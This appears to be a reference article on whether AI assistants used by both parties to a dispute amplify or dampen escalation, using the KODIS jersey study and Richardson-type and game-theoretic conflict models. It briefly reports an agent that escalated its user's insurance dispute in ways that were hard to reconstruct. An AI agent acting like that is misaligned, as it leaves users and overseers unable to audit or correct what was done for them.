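# Escalation When Both Sides of a Dispute Communicate Through AI Assistants

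## How a dispute runs through two assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can read a message, explain what its sender probably meant and write a reply. People use them this way at work and in disputes with partners, employers and insurers. When both sides of a dispute do so, they communicate through two assistants, each of which is *user-loyal*, meaning that it acts for one party and does not owe the other equal service. The party an assistant acts for is its *principal*, the legal term for the person an agent represents. The other party is the *counterparty*.

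A dispute begins when one party in a relationship makes a claim and the other rejects it. It *escalates* when hostility, demands or threats increase from one message to the next. Escalation can have many causes, such as a looming deadline, but it becomes a *spiral* when each side's hostility is a reaction to the other's. A dispute that ends without agreement has reached an *impasse*. It is not yet known whether a pair of user-loyal assistants makes spirals and impasses more or less common. The answer depends on what happens to a message on its way from one person to the other.

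### One message, two assistants

In one scenario, a buyer has paid an online seller $75 for a basketball jersey, a present for a sick nephew. The buyer believes the listing promised a Kobe Bryant jersey, but something else arrived. The seller maintains that the listing named no player and that all sales were final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario with a specialist in dispute resolution and paid people to play it out by text chat. They collected the conversations in *KODIS*, short for "Kobe dispute".

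*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a dispute that starts out close to a settlement. The seller offers $50 for the return of the jersey, proposes that both sides drop their reviews, and wants an apology. The buyer agrees about the reviews but asks for the full price and refuses to apologise. After three messages, they differ only over $25 and the apology. Then they turn to what the listing said. The seller denies ever having had a Kobe Bryant jersey, the buyer mentions a screenshot, and the seller replies, "Now you are lying." After that, the messages are mostly threats to worsen the review, publish the screenshot, report the buyer for fraud, or go to the Attorney General, and the seller walks away.

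No AI took part in that conversation, but we can trace how the accusation of lying would have passed between the buyer and the seller if each had used an assistant.

The seller's message reaches the buyer, who pastes it into an AI assistant and asks what to make of it. The assistant might interpret the line as an attempt at intimidation, or as the honest annoyance of a dealer who thinks a real Kobe Bryant jersey would cost thousands. The text supports both readings. The buyer reacts to both the seller's words and the assistant's interpretation, and instructs the assistant to "tell them I have proof." In drafting the reply, the assistant makes further choices, such as whether to mention the Attorney General or repeat the offer on the reviews. The buyer approves the draft, edits it, or never sees it because the assistant has permission to send it. Then the seller's assistant interprets the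 new message, the seller reacts, and the assistant drafts a reply that goes back to the buyer.

When two people argue directly, only they can make a message harsher or kinder. Assistants add two interpretations and two drafts, each of which can also change the tone. A slightly harsher interpretation by the buyer's assistant can lead to a slightly harsher draft, which the seller's assistant then interprets. A slightly kinder interpretation can likewise lead to a kinder draft. Since neither party ordinarily sees the other's conversation with the assistant, the seller cannot tell how much of the harshness came from the buyer.

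### How much the user hands over

How much of this a person controls depends on how much they delegate. An *adviser* comments on messages and leaves the writing to the user. A *drafter* writes messages for the user to approve, and a *delegate* sends them itself.

Research on *AI-mediated communication*, in which an AI system changes, suggests or writes messages between people, has concentrated on the writing. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) treats advice as a separate practice. A user may ask a chatbot whether to apologise or stand firm after an argument, then write the message without its help. The distinction matters when a dispute runs through two assistants because an assistant that gives advice can change how hostile the user feels without this showing in the message, while one that drafts can change the wording without changing the feeling.

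The approval step can change the outcome. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The same language model offered three kinds of help. It could propose a trade for the player to accept or change, criticise a trade the player had thought of, or trade by itself. More players preferred the proposing version (44%) than the autonomous one (19%). Yet only the groups with access to the autonomous version earned significantly more in total, because players who made the final decision often altered, overrode or ignored proposals that would have left the group better off.

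Trading chips involves no grievance, and the players could not talk freely, so the experiment cannot show what happens to hostility. It does show that people who can edit messages change what is sent. In a quarrel, a person may be furious and remove the politeness from a draft, but may also know the other party well enough to cut the one sentence that would hurt them.

Assistants' loyalty to their users comes largely from the way companies build them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants whose work affected people other than their user. They describe a "single-user assumption" in the design of these assistants. Memory, personal settings and the authority to give instructions all belong to one person, the standard chat format has a single slot for human input, and training rewards a good response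 to whoever fills it. Chen and colleagues use the term *non-user* for someone who does not operate the assistant but whose words or data end up in it. The seller is a non-user of the buyer's assistant, which knows the seller only through text the buyer pasted in and the buyer's account of the dispute.

This is a more limited kind of loyalty than a lawyer's. A lawyer knows that the opponent has a case, and professional rules govern their dealings. A chatbot may have only one version of events, and its user may not keep that in mind. Most of the 26 people whom Wan and Hwang interviewed saw AI as a neutral third party, and several contrasted it with friends, who would take their side whatever they had done. However, *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News in June 2026, warns that a chatbot with only one partner's account of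 a fight is unlikely to offer an objective view of it, and that many chatbots lean towards telling users that they are right.

### What people do without assistants

The KODIS conversations, in which people conduct such disputes without assistants, give a baseline for judging what changes when both sides use one.

Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries between November 2023 and June 2024. The buyer and seller read different versions of events so that they would argue over facts as well as money. Before the chat, each participant divided 100 points among four goals according to how much each mattered to them: the refund, the other side's review, their own review, and an apology. Participants earned $3.50 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3, proportional to the points they secured. After eight messages, either side could make a formal offer or walk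 away, and walking away brought a flat bonus of 70 cents. Some participants found no partner in time and argued with the language model GPT-4 instead.

Rakshit and colleagues analysed 2,025 of the disputes between people, which averaged 10.7 messages. Nineteen percent ended in impasse, compared with 3% in CaSiNo, a comparable collection in which pairs bargain over supplies for a camping trip. After the chat, participants rated how much frustration they and the other party had expressed. The impasse rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the highest frustration ratings and 6% in the quarter with the lowest.

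An impasse didn't always mean that someone had lost their temper. Leaving paid a flat 70 cents, about 23% of the full bonus, so participants earned more by leaving if the deal on the table was worth fewer than 23 points to them. The frustration ratings also have a weakness, because someone who has just walked out of a conversation may remember it as angrier than it was.

As a second measure, Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message, given the conversation up to that point. Buyers opened angrier than sellers whether or not the dispute later ended in agreement, but the two kinds of dispute began to differ almost immediately after the first round. In disputes that ended in impasse, sellers responded to the buyer's anger with anger, and the buyer grew angrier. In disputes that settled, sellers stayed calm and the buyer's anger faded. Sellers who reached an agreement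 also expressed more compassion from the beginning, and buyers returned it.

A calm seller may calm the buyer, an explanation that fits a good deal of older research on conflict, but the pattern is only a correlation because nobody told some sellers to stay calm and others to hit back. The buyer in a failed dispute may have been more unreasonable in ways that an anger score does not capture, and the seller's irritation may have been a response to that. Two people whose goals left little room for a trade may also have become angry because they were failing to agree, and would have failed anyway. Sellers in the failed disputes showed little compassion at the start, before a spiral had time to develop, which suggests that some of these pairs differed from the outset.

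GPT-4o's anger scores are also imperfect. Their correlation with the frustration that participants reported was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The participants were also anonymous strangers in a single invented quarrel, with only a few dollars at stake. A divorcing couple or a firm and its supplier might behave differently. Still, the KODIS results show that a spiral is visible in text, message by message, and that it goes along with failure even when failure usually costs money. Later studies have reused the quarrel for that reason. Some, such as *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), put AI models in both roles, and others, such as *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), put a human or AI mediator between the parties.

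### Why anger works in a deal and backfires in a dispute

The gap between 19% and 3% reflects a difference between two situations that people often call negotiation. In deal-making, the parties negotiate over something they might gain in the future. They don't need an existing relationship, and if talks fail, each can try someone else. For example, a customer who dislikes one car dealer's price can visit another dealer. In a dispute, the parties already have a relationship that has gone wrong, and they argue about the past. Neither can turn to someone else, because another seller can't settle what the first one promised.

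Anger means something different in a negotiation over a deal than it does in a dispute. An angry customer haggling over a car seems to have reached a limit and to be about to leave. The dealer can keep the sale by making a concession, without admitting any wrongdoing. Experiments on deal-making have found that people make concessions to an angry counterpart. In the jersey dispute, the buyer's anger comes with an accusation of cheating, and a seller who gives in also accepts the accusation, or seems to. The seller has a reputation to defend and can retaliate with another bad review. According to Hale and colleagues, entrenched disputants stop looking for a compromise and try to overpower each other, first by appealing to justice and then by threatening harm, and each threat invites a larger one.

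The contrast has exceptions. Hale and colleagues point out that people in some cultures often accept anger as a normal way of pressing one's interests, while in cultures where a person's worth depends on the regard of others, anger is more likely to provoke retaliation. Still, the difference affects what an assistant should advise. "Show them you are angry" could be good advice for buying a car and bad advice for getting a refund, and a user who asks for help with "a negotiation" has not said which kind they mean.

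### Who already does this

Reports from 2026 show that people take their quarrels to AI. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social uses for AI, though that figure covers far more than disputes. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) quotes slips from a box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in parks and streets for anonymous confessions about AI. One person had AI write a breakup text, and another wrote, "I used AI to win an argument. Lol, not proud, but I won." A psychotherapist cited in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) had seen a sharp rise over six months in clients who brought up AI when discussing their relationships, and some of her colleagues report harm.

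The consulting and insurance firm Gallagher surveyed 501 British employers. Among those with a growing number of bullying, harassment or discrimination disputes, 33% named employees' use of AI to prepare complaints as a contributing cause, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*. The figure reflects the employers' view of complaints against them, and a better-written complaint is not necessarily more hostile.

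Delegates are rarer in these accounts. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can handle the user's email and chat accounts. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li relays a report that an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened its investigation. The user may well have been pleased, but Li adds that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

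Evidence that both sides of one quarrel use assistants is much scarcer. The closest is *ASIDE* (2026), a study of ten young couples in which 13 of the 20 partners had used AI tools after conflicts. In at least three couples, then, both partners had done so, though perhaps not over the same conflict. The sample is tiny and came through university social media and personal networks, so it can't be used to estimate how common this is in the population. But the two sides don't need to coordinate, so as more people consult an assistant when they are angry, more of them will be writing to someone who does the same.

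In the jersey dispute, the buyer opens with some anger, and the outcome is correlated with how much of it the seller returns. If each side has an assistant that interprets incoming messages and shapes outgoing ones, the question in its simplest form is whether each side returns more or less hostility than it would have alone.

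## When equations of mutual hostility predict runaway escalation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War. The equations describe two countries that each build up weapons because the other does. He published them in 1919, but they reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares their role in the study of arms races with that of supply and demand in the study of markets. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding interpreted the two quantities as hostility instead of weapons. On that reading, the equations also apply to a quarrel between two people.

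### Richardson's equations

Let x be A's hostility towards B, and y be B's hostility towards A. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which A's hostility changes. The term ky is A's reaction to B, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −ax lowers A's hostility, and lowers it faster the higher it is. Richardson thought of a as fatigue, since weapons exhaust the country that pays for them. In a quarrel, a could stand for fading anger or the effort of keeping the fight going. The constant g is a grievance that A holds against B whatever B is doing now. For the buyer of the jersey, it would be the $75 and the wrong shirt. The second equation does the same for B, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

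Hostility stays where it is when both rates are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these two equations together gives the resting levels:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Two people at exactly these levels would remain there. To find out whether they return after a disturbance, suppose that A's hostility is above its resting level by an amount u and B's by an amount v. The grievances cancel out, which leaves du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. Now suppose that u and v both grow or shrink at a steady rate λ, in proportion to e^(λt). Then (λ + a)u = kv and (λ + b)v = lu. Multiplying these two equations together removes u and v:

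(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

This quadratic has two real solutions. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both solutions are negative, because their product is positive and their sum is negative, so any disturbance dies away. If ab is less than kl, one solution is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) derives the same condition.

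A pair is stable when its combined self-restraint, ab, exceeds its combined reactivity, kl. If both people in a stable pair have grievances, their hostility settles at a positive level, which rises steeply as kl approaches ab. When kl equals ab, hostility never settles and climbs at a steady pace. When kl exceeds ab, it climbs faster and faster.

Neither g nor h appears in the condition, so a serious grievance can make a stable pair more hostile but can't make it unstable. Goodwill counts as a negative grievance. If two people are fond of each other but so touchy that kl exceeds ab, the resting level becomes a tipping point. A quarrel that starts below that level subsides, while one that starts above it escalates without limit.

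### The same loop, message by message

People in a dispute usually take turns, so it is easier to count messages than days. The version below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. The hostility of each message depends on the last message from the other side:

A's message = rA × (B's last message) + cA

B's message = rB × (A's last message) + cB

Here c is the standing grievance and r is *reactivity*, the hostility that a party returns for each unit it receives. When a party uses an assistant, r has three parts:

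r = interpretation factor × human reactivity × drafting factor

An interpretation factor of 1.3 means the assistant's explanation makes an incoming message seem 30% more hostile than it would have seemed to the user alone. A drafting factor of 0.7 means the assistant removes 30% of the hostility the user would have returned. A factor of 1 leaves the hostility unchanged. An adviser mainly affects interpretation, while a drafter or delegate also changes the outgoing text.

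Suppose B's message contains one extra unit of hostility. A's reply then contains rA extra units, and B's next message contains rA × rB. That product is the *loop gain*, the factor by which one full exchange multiplies hostility. If it is below 1, the extra unit shrinks on every round, and A's messages settle at:

(cA + rA·cB) / (1 − rA·rB)

This is Richardson's result in another form. If rA is k/a and rB is l/b, the loop gain is kl/(ab), which is below 1 exactly when ab exceeds kl.

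Two people without assistants, each with a reactivity of 0.9 and a grievance of 1, have a loop gain of 0.81, and both settle at a hostility of 1.9/0.19 = 10. If each uses an assistant with an interpretation factor of 1.3, reactivity rises to 1.17 and the loop gain to about 1.37, so hostility grows without limit. If the assistants also soften the drafts by a factor of 0.7, reactivity falls to 0.819 and both people settle at about 5.5. The table shows how hostility changes in the three pairs after an opening message with a hostility of 1, counting both sides' messages.

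| Assistants on both sides | Reactivity | Message 5 | Message 10 | Message 20 | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Harsher interpretation | 1.17 | 7.0 | 22.4 | 130 | none |
| Harsher interpretation, softer drafts | 0.819 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

The starting pair was already close to the limit, so a small change in interpretation had a large effect. An interpretation factor of 1.06 would more than double their resting level, to about 22, and one just over 1.11 would leave them with no resting level. For a pair with a reactivity of 0.5, an interpretation factor of 1.3 would raise the level only from 2 to about 2.9. The same assistant could therefore do much more harm in a bitter disagreement than in a mild one.

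The table also shows that a runaway dispute would be hard to recognise from a short transcript. By the fifth message the unstable pair has reached 7, still below the 10 at which the stable pair eventually settles. In a dispute as short as the typical KODIS one, hostility can cause harm well before anyone could tell whether the loop gain is above or below 1.

Two assistants multiply the loop gain by the product of their four factors, two for interpretation and two for drafting. They dampen the dispute if the product is below 1 and intensify it if the product is above 1. If an assistant's harsh interpretation multiplies the gain by 1.3, its softer drafts must multiply it by about 0.77 to cancel the effect. An angry user who puts the insults back into a draft moves the drafting factor back towards 1.

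Softer drafts don't necessarily leave the users feeling better. In the last row of the table, the messages settle at 5.5, but each reader experiences them as about 7.2 because the interpretation factor is 1.3. Each user then thinks worse of the other than the other's words justify, which could matter when they next speak without assistants.

### What one calm side can do

Since the loop gain is the product of the two parties' reactivities, either party can bring it below 1. Suppose A has the harsh assistant and a reactivity of 1.17, while B stays calm and returns half the hostility it receives, so the loop gain is 0.585. With a grievance of 1 on each side, A's hostility settles at about 5.2 and B's at about 3.6. Both are less hostile than the original pair without assistants, although A has become more reactive.

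The outcome is much worse when the two sides differ less. Suppose both assistants interpret messages harshly, but only B's softens its drafts. B's reactivity is then 0.819 and A's is 1.17, so the loop gain is about 0.96. In the model, softening by one assistant can thus keep hostility from growing without limit, but A's messages still settle at about 52 and B's at about 44, several times the level of two people with no assistants.

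Beckmann and colleagues also examine a variant in which each party responds to changes in the other's hostility instead of to its level. For example, someone who has grown used to a rude colleague may react only when the colleague becomes ruder than usual. If both parties answer an increase with a smaller one, they return to their normal levels, and Beckmann and colleagues find that a party that reacts weakly can offset an aggressive opponent. In a dispute that followed this pattern, a steadily harsh tone would do little damage, but a sudden change of tone, perhaps because one side had just started using an assistant, would set off a reaction.

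Halving the grievance c on both sides halves the resting level of hostility in a stable pair, so an assistant can also reduce hostility by helping to settle the refund, without softening the wording of any message. When a pair's loop gain is above 1, this can prevent runaway escalation only if the grievance disappears or turns into goodwill. With a reactivity of 1.17 and a goodwill of 1 on each side, a quarrel dies down only if it starts below about 5.9.

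### Why hostility does not grow for ever

The equations predict unlimited growth in hostility because they treat reactions as linear, so that twice the hostility always produces twice the response. Real messages can only get so hostile, because people run out of worse things to write. People also stop writing, since the participants in KODIS could walk away and a real customer can go to court.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret the runaway case. The first assumes a threshold at which the conflict becomes a different kind of conflict, as when an arms race becomes a war. In a dispute, the threshold might be the point at which someone blocks the other person or hires a lawyer. The second sets an upper limit on the quantity. If x and y are the shares of airtime that two broadcasters give to a scandal, neither can exceed 100%, so the escalation ends when both reach that limit.

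A loop gain above 1 describes how a dispute behaves while it is escalating. What happens afterwards depends on how people respond to very hostile messages, so later models replace Richardson's straight lines with curves.

### The marriage model

The psychologist John Gottman and the mathematician James Murray worked with colleagues on a model of couples' conversations, which Cook, Tyson and colleagues (1995), in *Mathematics of marital conflict*, set out. Observers give each turn of speech a score that rises with affection, humour and interest and falls with contempt, belligerence and defensiveness. The model then divides a person's next score into a part that comes from the person and a part that comes from the spouse:

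wife's next score = inertia × her last score + her constant + influence of her husband's last score

The husband's score follows the same pattern, with his own numbers and his wife's latest score.

*Emotional inertia* measures how much of a person's mood carries over from one turn to the next. Without any influence from the spouse, the score settles at the constant divided by (1 − inertia), which is the person's *uninfluenced set point*. If two people with the same set point of 0.4 both start in a bad mood, at −2, then after three turns the one with an inertia of 0.5 has recovered to 0.1, while the one with an inertia of 0.9 is still at about −1.3.

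The *influence function* is a curve that gives the effect of the spouse's score. It can be steeper for negative scores, so that a sneer does more harm than a joke does good, or it can stay flat until the spouse becomes very unpleasant and then drop sharply.

Cook and colleagues used the model to understand an earlier finding that the balance between positive and negative behaviour in a couple's conversation could predict whether the marriage would break up. Their results led them to hypothesize that unstable marriages start with a mismatch between the husband's and the wife's influence functions. The loop gain cannot capture this mismatch because it depends only on the product of the two reactivities. A pair with reactivities of 0.9 and 0.9 has the same loop gain as a pair with 0.45 and 1.8, but if Cook and colleagues are right, the second pair may be worse off. That would be a concern when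 only one side of a dispute has an assistant, or when the two assistants behave very differently, although findings about marriages may not apply to disputes such as refund claims.

The model also separates two things that an assistant might change. The assistant alters the influence function when it interprets a message, and it could alter the inertia by talking with the user between messages, which might calm the user down or keep the anger fresh. The message-by-message calculation includes both in a single number, r.

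### How a dispute can lock in

Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamics of two-actor cooperation-competition conflict models*, turned the marriage model into a general model of conflict between two people, groups or nations. They gave the influence function a fixed S-shape, the hyperbolic tangent or tanh. It is nearly a straight line for mild emotions and levels off for strong ones, which prevents hostility from growing for ever. With the actors' standing moods set to zero, the equations are:

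dx/dt = −mx + c·tanh(y)

dy/dt = −my + c·tanh(x)

In this model, x and y are the two actors' emotional states, which are positive when the actor is friendly and negative when it is hostile. The constant m pulls each actor back to neutral, and c is the strength of the feedback, or how strongly one actor influences the other.

Liebovitch and colleagues use "cooperation" for the case where c is positive on both sides. The word is misleading for a dispute, because a positive c means only that each actor moves in the same direction as the other, answering friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility. A spiral of mutual hostility therefore counts as "cooperation". In what they call "competition", one actor's gain is the other's misery, and the winner ends in a good mood and the loser in a bad one.

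With m at 0.9 and c at 0.5, both actors return to neutral wherever they start. Once c exceeds m, neutral becomes unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, and two stable states appear, one in which both actors are friendly and one in which both are hostile. With c at 3, these states are at about 3.3 and −3.3. If both actors start out friendly, they stay friendly, but if one starts at 1 and the other at −2, both end up hostile.

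Once both actors reach −3.3, the dispute has *locked in*. If one then jumps to 2 in a single conciliatory gesture, both slide back to −3.3. When the two actors are alike, a gesture works only if it is warmer than the other actor is hostile. A lasting change in how they react is more likely to work, because if c falls below 0.9, the hostile state disappears and both drift back to neutral. In this model, an assistant that consistently weakens its user's reactions could end a dispute that a single generous message would not.

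One actor can also change the outcome alone. If it reverses its feedback, answering hostility with friendliness, both actors swing around neutral by smaller and smaller amounts. The result then depends on how long the reversal lasts. In one simulation of a competitive conflict, the losing actor reversed its feedback for 0.75 units of time and remained the loser. When it did so for 1.5 units, winner and loser changed places. Liebovitch and colleagues relate one side's ability to defuse a conflict to Charles Osgood's 1960s strategy of gradual tension reduction. But an actor with reversed feedback also answers friendliness with hostility, which a sensible peacemaker would not do, so the simulation is a poor guide to when a real disputant should make a concession.

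Liebovitch and colleagues studied actors with the same m. Jacobo-Villegas, Nava-Sedeño and Obregón-Quintana (2025), in *Asymmetric Outcomes in Two-Actor Conflict Dynamics*, let m differ between actors and gave each actor a number p, which measures how steeply the feedback rises, so that c·tanh(y) becomes c·tanh(py). The two stable states now appear when the product of both actors' c and p exceeds the product of their resistances to change, m. This condition has the same form as Richardson's kl > ab, so one calm side can again be enough to keep those states from appearing. Unequal actors can also get stuck at different levels of hostility, one moderate and the other extreme.

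The extra number helps to distinguish interpretation from drafting. Because p multiplies the hostility an actor receives, it acts as the interpretation factor. The number c multiplies the hostility sent back, so it includes the drafting factor. The two are interchangeable in the linear calculation, but not when the curve levels off. In that case, harsh interpretation makes it easier for a dispute to lock in but can't raise the maximum hostility, which is c/m. Softer drafting makes lock-in less likely and also lowers the maximum. If real disputes follow such a curve, an assistant has more control over the maximum hostility through drafting than through interpretation.

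### How well the models fit the evidence

The mathematics is sound, but there is much less evidence that people or countries behave this way. Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two rival alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. Smith points out that exponential growth has other possible causes. Each country might have had an arms industry that pushed spending up regardless of what the other did, or both might have been reacting to a third country. There is a similar doubt about the KODIS transcripts, because two people can both grow angrier when no deal is in sight without reacting to each other.

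Surveys of arms race research, including one that Smith co-wrote, mostly find little evidence that stable equations of Richardson's type describe military spending over time. India and Pakistan were a more promising case. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 looked like a stable pattern of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend on how researchers measure spending and which other factors they include, so a researcher can keep trying different choices until the equations fit.

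Beckmann and colleagues tested the version closest to a quarrel, where x and y are levels of hostility. They used a database of news events from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and the years around it. Each event had a score for how hostile or cooperative it was, and a country's running total served as its level of hostility. If hostility tends to fade, as the term −ax implies, a country's own running total should help to predict its next actions. It did not help before, during or after the war. The equations also cannot explain the three large peaks in the fighting, which matched military campaigns, or its interruption by the rainy season. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the model is of limited use for hostility, though it might still suit arms races.

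Their results give more support to the part of the model that matters most for assistants, which is how each side reacts to the other. For each country, the other's actions and running total both helped to predict its own actions. The test found no sign of the self-restraint that is supposed to hold this reaction back. These results don't show that one country's actions caused the other's, and armies that plan offensives for months are very different from two people exchanging emails. Still, it would be unwise to assume that hostility fades by itself fast enough to prevent escalation.

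The curved models have had even less testing. Liebovitch and colleagues argue that their results agree with what conflict researchers have observed, such as people in cooperative relationships ending up in similar moods. They describe laboratory experiments that could test their new predictions, but do not run them. Jacobo-Villegas and colleagues present no data. The marriage model is more closely tied to behaviour because its scores come from real conversations, but Cook and colleagues offer their finding about mismatched couples as a hypothesis.

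All these models also leave out much of what people do in disputes. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They don't account for someone who mistakes a harmless message for an insult, or who threatens a lawsuit because threats have worked before. The illustration also treats reactivity as fixed, though a user's reactivity may change with the topic, the time of day or the assistant's last answer, and its values of 0.9 and 1.3 are not estimates.

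### Does a faster reply make things worse?

An assistant can write a reply in seconds, so it would be useful to know whether speed affects stability. In Richardson's equations, each side reacts immediately. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied what happens when it takes time τ for hostility to have an effect:

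dx/dt = k·y(t − τ) − a·x(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = l·x(t − τ) − b·y(t − τ) + h

Once the equations include a delay, the condition ab > kl is no longer enough to keep hostility stable. The delay must also be shorter than a critical value, which is π/(2(a + k)) when the two sides are alike. If the delay is longer, hostility swings above and below its resting level by growing amounts. An earlier analysis by Hill put the critical delay at three times the correct value.

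With time in days, a = 1 and k = 0.9, the critical delay is about 0.83 days, or 20 hours. A larger k lowers this limit, so more reactive people have less time. Taken literally, the result favours quick replies. Faria and Martynyuk also warn that slow decisions can turn a balance into fluctuations, but they are referring to the time governments need for intelligence, parliamentary debate and building factories.

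The result doesn't carry over easily to messages, because the delay affects both terms on the right-hand side. A reacts late to B, which makes sense if B's message takes a day to arrive. But A's self-restraint also depends on how hostile A was a day ago. A person who has already calmed down would go on calming down as if still furious, which produces the swings. Such a delay may describe a government that can't stop a weapons programme at short notice, but an angry person's mood doesn't have one.

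If only the reaction is late, the earlier calculation changes to:

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl·e^(−2λτ)

Suppose that ab exceeds kl. For a disturbance that doesn't shrink, the left side is at least ab, while the right side is at most kl. The two can't be equal, so every disturbance shrinks, however long the sides wait to reply.

Delay slows a runaway dispute. Let a and b be 1 and k and l be 1.17, with time in days. With instant reactions, the excess hostility eventually doubles about every four days. If each reaction takes a day, it doubles about every nine. The dispute escalates in both cases, but slower growth leaves more time for somebody to step in. Assistants that cut the time between messages would leave less time to intervene, even if they didn't change the tone.

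No party in these models becomes less reactive while a message waits for an answer. Yet people expect to calm down when they sleep on a reply, and cooling-off periods are based on the same expectation. If anger does fade before the user responds, waiting lowers r itself, and an assistant that has a reply ready within seconds can raise the loop gain without making the wording harsher.

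## Escalation that begins with a misread message

Richardson's equations treat hostility as a reflex, but people in a dispute also guess at the other side's motives, and they can guess wrong. When the jersey seller writes that all sales are final, the buyer may see a shop quoting its policy or a cheat refusing to listen. A wrong guess can start an escalation between two people who would both rather settle.

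Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Mistrust* is doubt about what the other side wants or can do. *Misperception* is a mistaken view of what it did. *Misunderstanding* is doubt about how the other side saw one's own actions. A seller who suspects a scam mistrusts the buyer. If the seller then takes a neutral question for a threat, that is a misperception, and if the buyer doesn't realize this, there is also a misunderstanding. An assistant could affect all three, but none of the models below includes one, so applying them to assistants is an inference.

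### Two opposite mistakes about an opponent

The political scientist Robert Jervis compared two explanations of war in a 1976 book. In the *spiral model*, each side makes threats or builds weapons to protect itself, and the other mistakes this defence for aggression and responds in kind. In the *deterrence model*, an aggressor doubts that its opponent will resist, and every concession invites another demand. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, leaders in both models adopt a policy that backfires because they wrongly expect it to make the other side comply. That policy is a threat in the spiral model and a concession in the deterrence model.

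The two models therefore lead to opposite advice. During the Cold War, one school wanted the United States to be friendly to the Soviet Union so that nobody would misjudge American motives, while another wanted it to be tough. Jervis wrote in *War and Misperception* (1988) that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility had led to war. He thought Britain and France would have fought Hitler much earlier if they had understood him. He was less sure about the First World War, because historians still could not tell whether Britain had judged German intentions correctly.

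Some bullying also provokes a spiral. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a state that pushes another around because it thinks the other is a coward. Such a spiral may be slow or never start, because the bully knows it is doing harm and learns from a firm response that the other state is not a coward. Someone who causes offence by accident gets no such correction, because the other side's anger seems to come from nowhere.

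An assistant can presumably contribute to this kind of escalation by changing what its user believes about the other side's intentions. Jervis observed that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives, and seldom that they misread the situation it faced. Similarly, a buyer who receives the wrong shirt can take the seller for a cheat when the seller's supplier made the error. The buyer's assistant, which has heard only one side, could make the same mistake. If it treats every harsh message from the seller as an attack, it could escalate a dispute with an honest seller, but it will serve the buyer badly against a real cheat if it assumes all such messages are defensive.

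### How much mistrust peace can survive

In 1997 Andrew Kydd turned the spiral model into a game between states that do not know each other's motives. Some are "greedy" and want war, while others only want security. An arms build-up is evidence of greed in this game, so fear is rational and a spiral can start without psychological bias. A state can also hold back from arming to show that it is not greedy.

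Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a simpler version. Each side acts in a friendly or a hostile way. Each gets 1 if both are friendly and 0 if both are hostile. If only one is hostile, it gets G, which is less than 1, and the friendly side loses L. An ordinary party does best by matching the other side, but a committed aggressor is hostile whatever happens. Let p be the probability that the other side is an aggressor. If ordinary parties are expected to be friendly, friendliness is worthwhile when:

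(1 − p) − pL ≥ (1 − p)G

p ≤ (1 − G) / (1 − G + L)

With G at 0.5 and L at 1, the limit is one third. If either side's suspicion exceeds that limit, both become hostile, even if both are ordinary and would prefer peace. Trust on one side doesn't prevent this, because the trusting side knows the other will act on its fear.

Parties who take turns, as people in a dispute usually do, can tolerate more mistrust, because a friendly opening can get a friendly reply. But the reader may take the opening for a hostile one. If that happens with probability e, the limit for the party that moves first becomes:

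1 − L / ((1 − e)(1 + L))

With L still at 1, the limit is 0.47 when e is 5%. It falls back to one third when e is 25%, so taking turns no longer helps, and at 50% nobody can trust the other side enough to open with a friendly move. An assistant that misread friendly messages more often than its user would lower this limit, and one that misread them less often would raise it.

Errors also increase conflict in the deterrence model. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, an attacker profits from hostility if the defender doesn't respond, and the defender wants to retaliate only against real hostility. Suppose the attacker gains 1.5 from an unanswered attack and loses 1 if it suffers retaliation while behaving well, with the defender's payoffs as before. At an error rate of 5%, the attacker attacks about 2% of the time and the defender retaliates against 36% of the acts that look hostile. At 20%,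 these figures rise to 9% and 45%. The defender hesitates to retaliate when an apparently hostile act might be a mistake, and the attacker can exploit that hesitation. So if assistants made misreading more common, they could increase both accidental quarrels and deliberate exploitation.

### One error between two reciprocators

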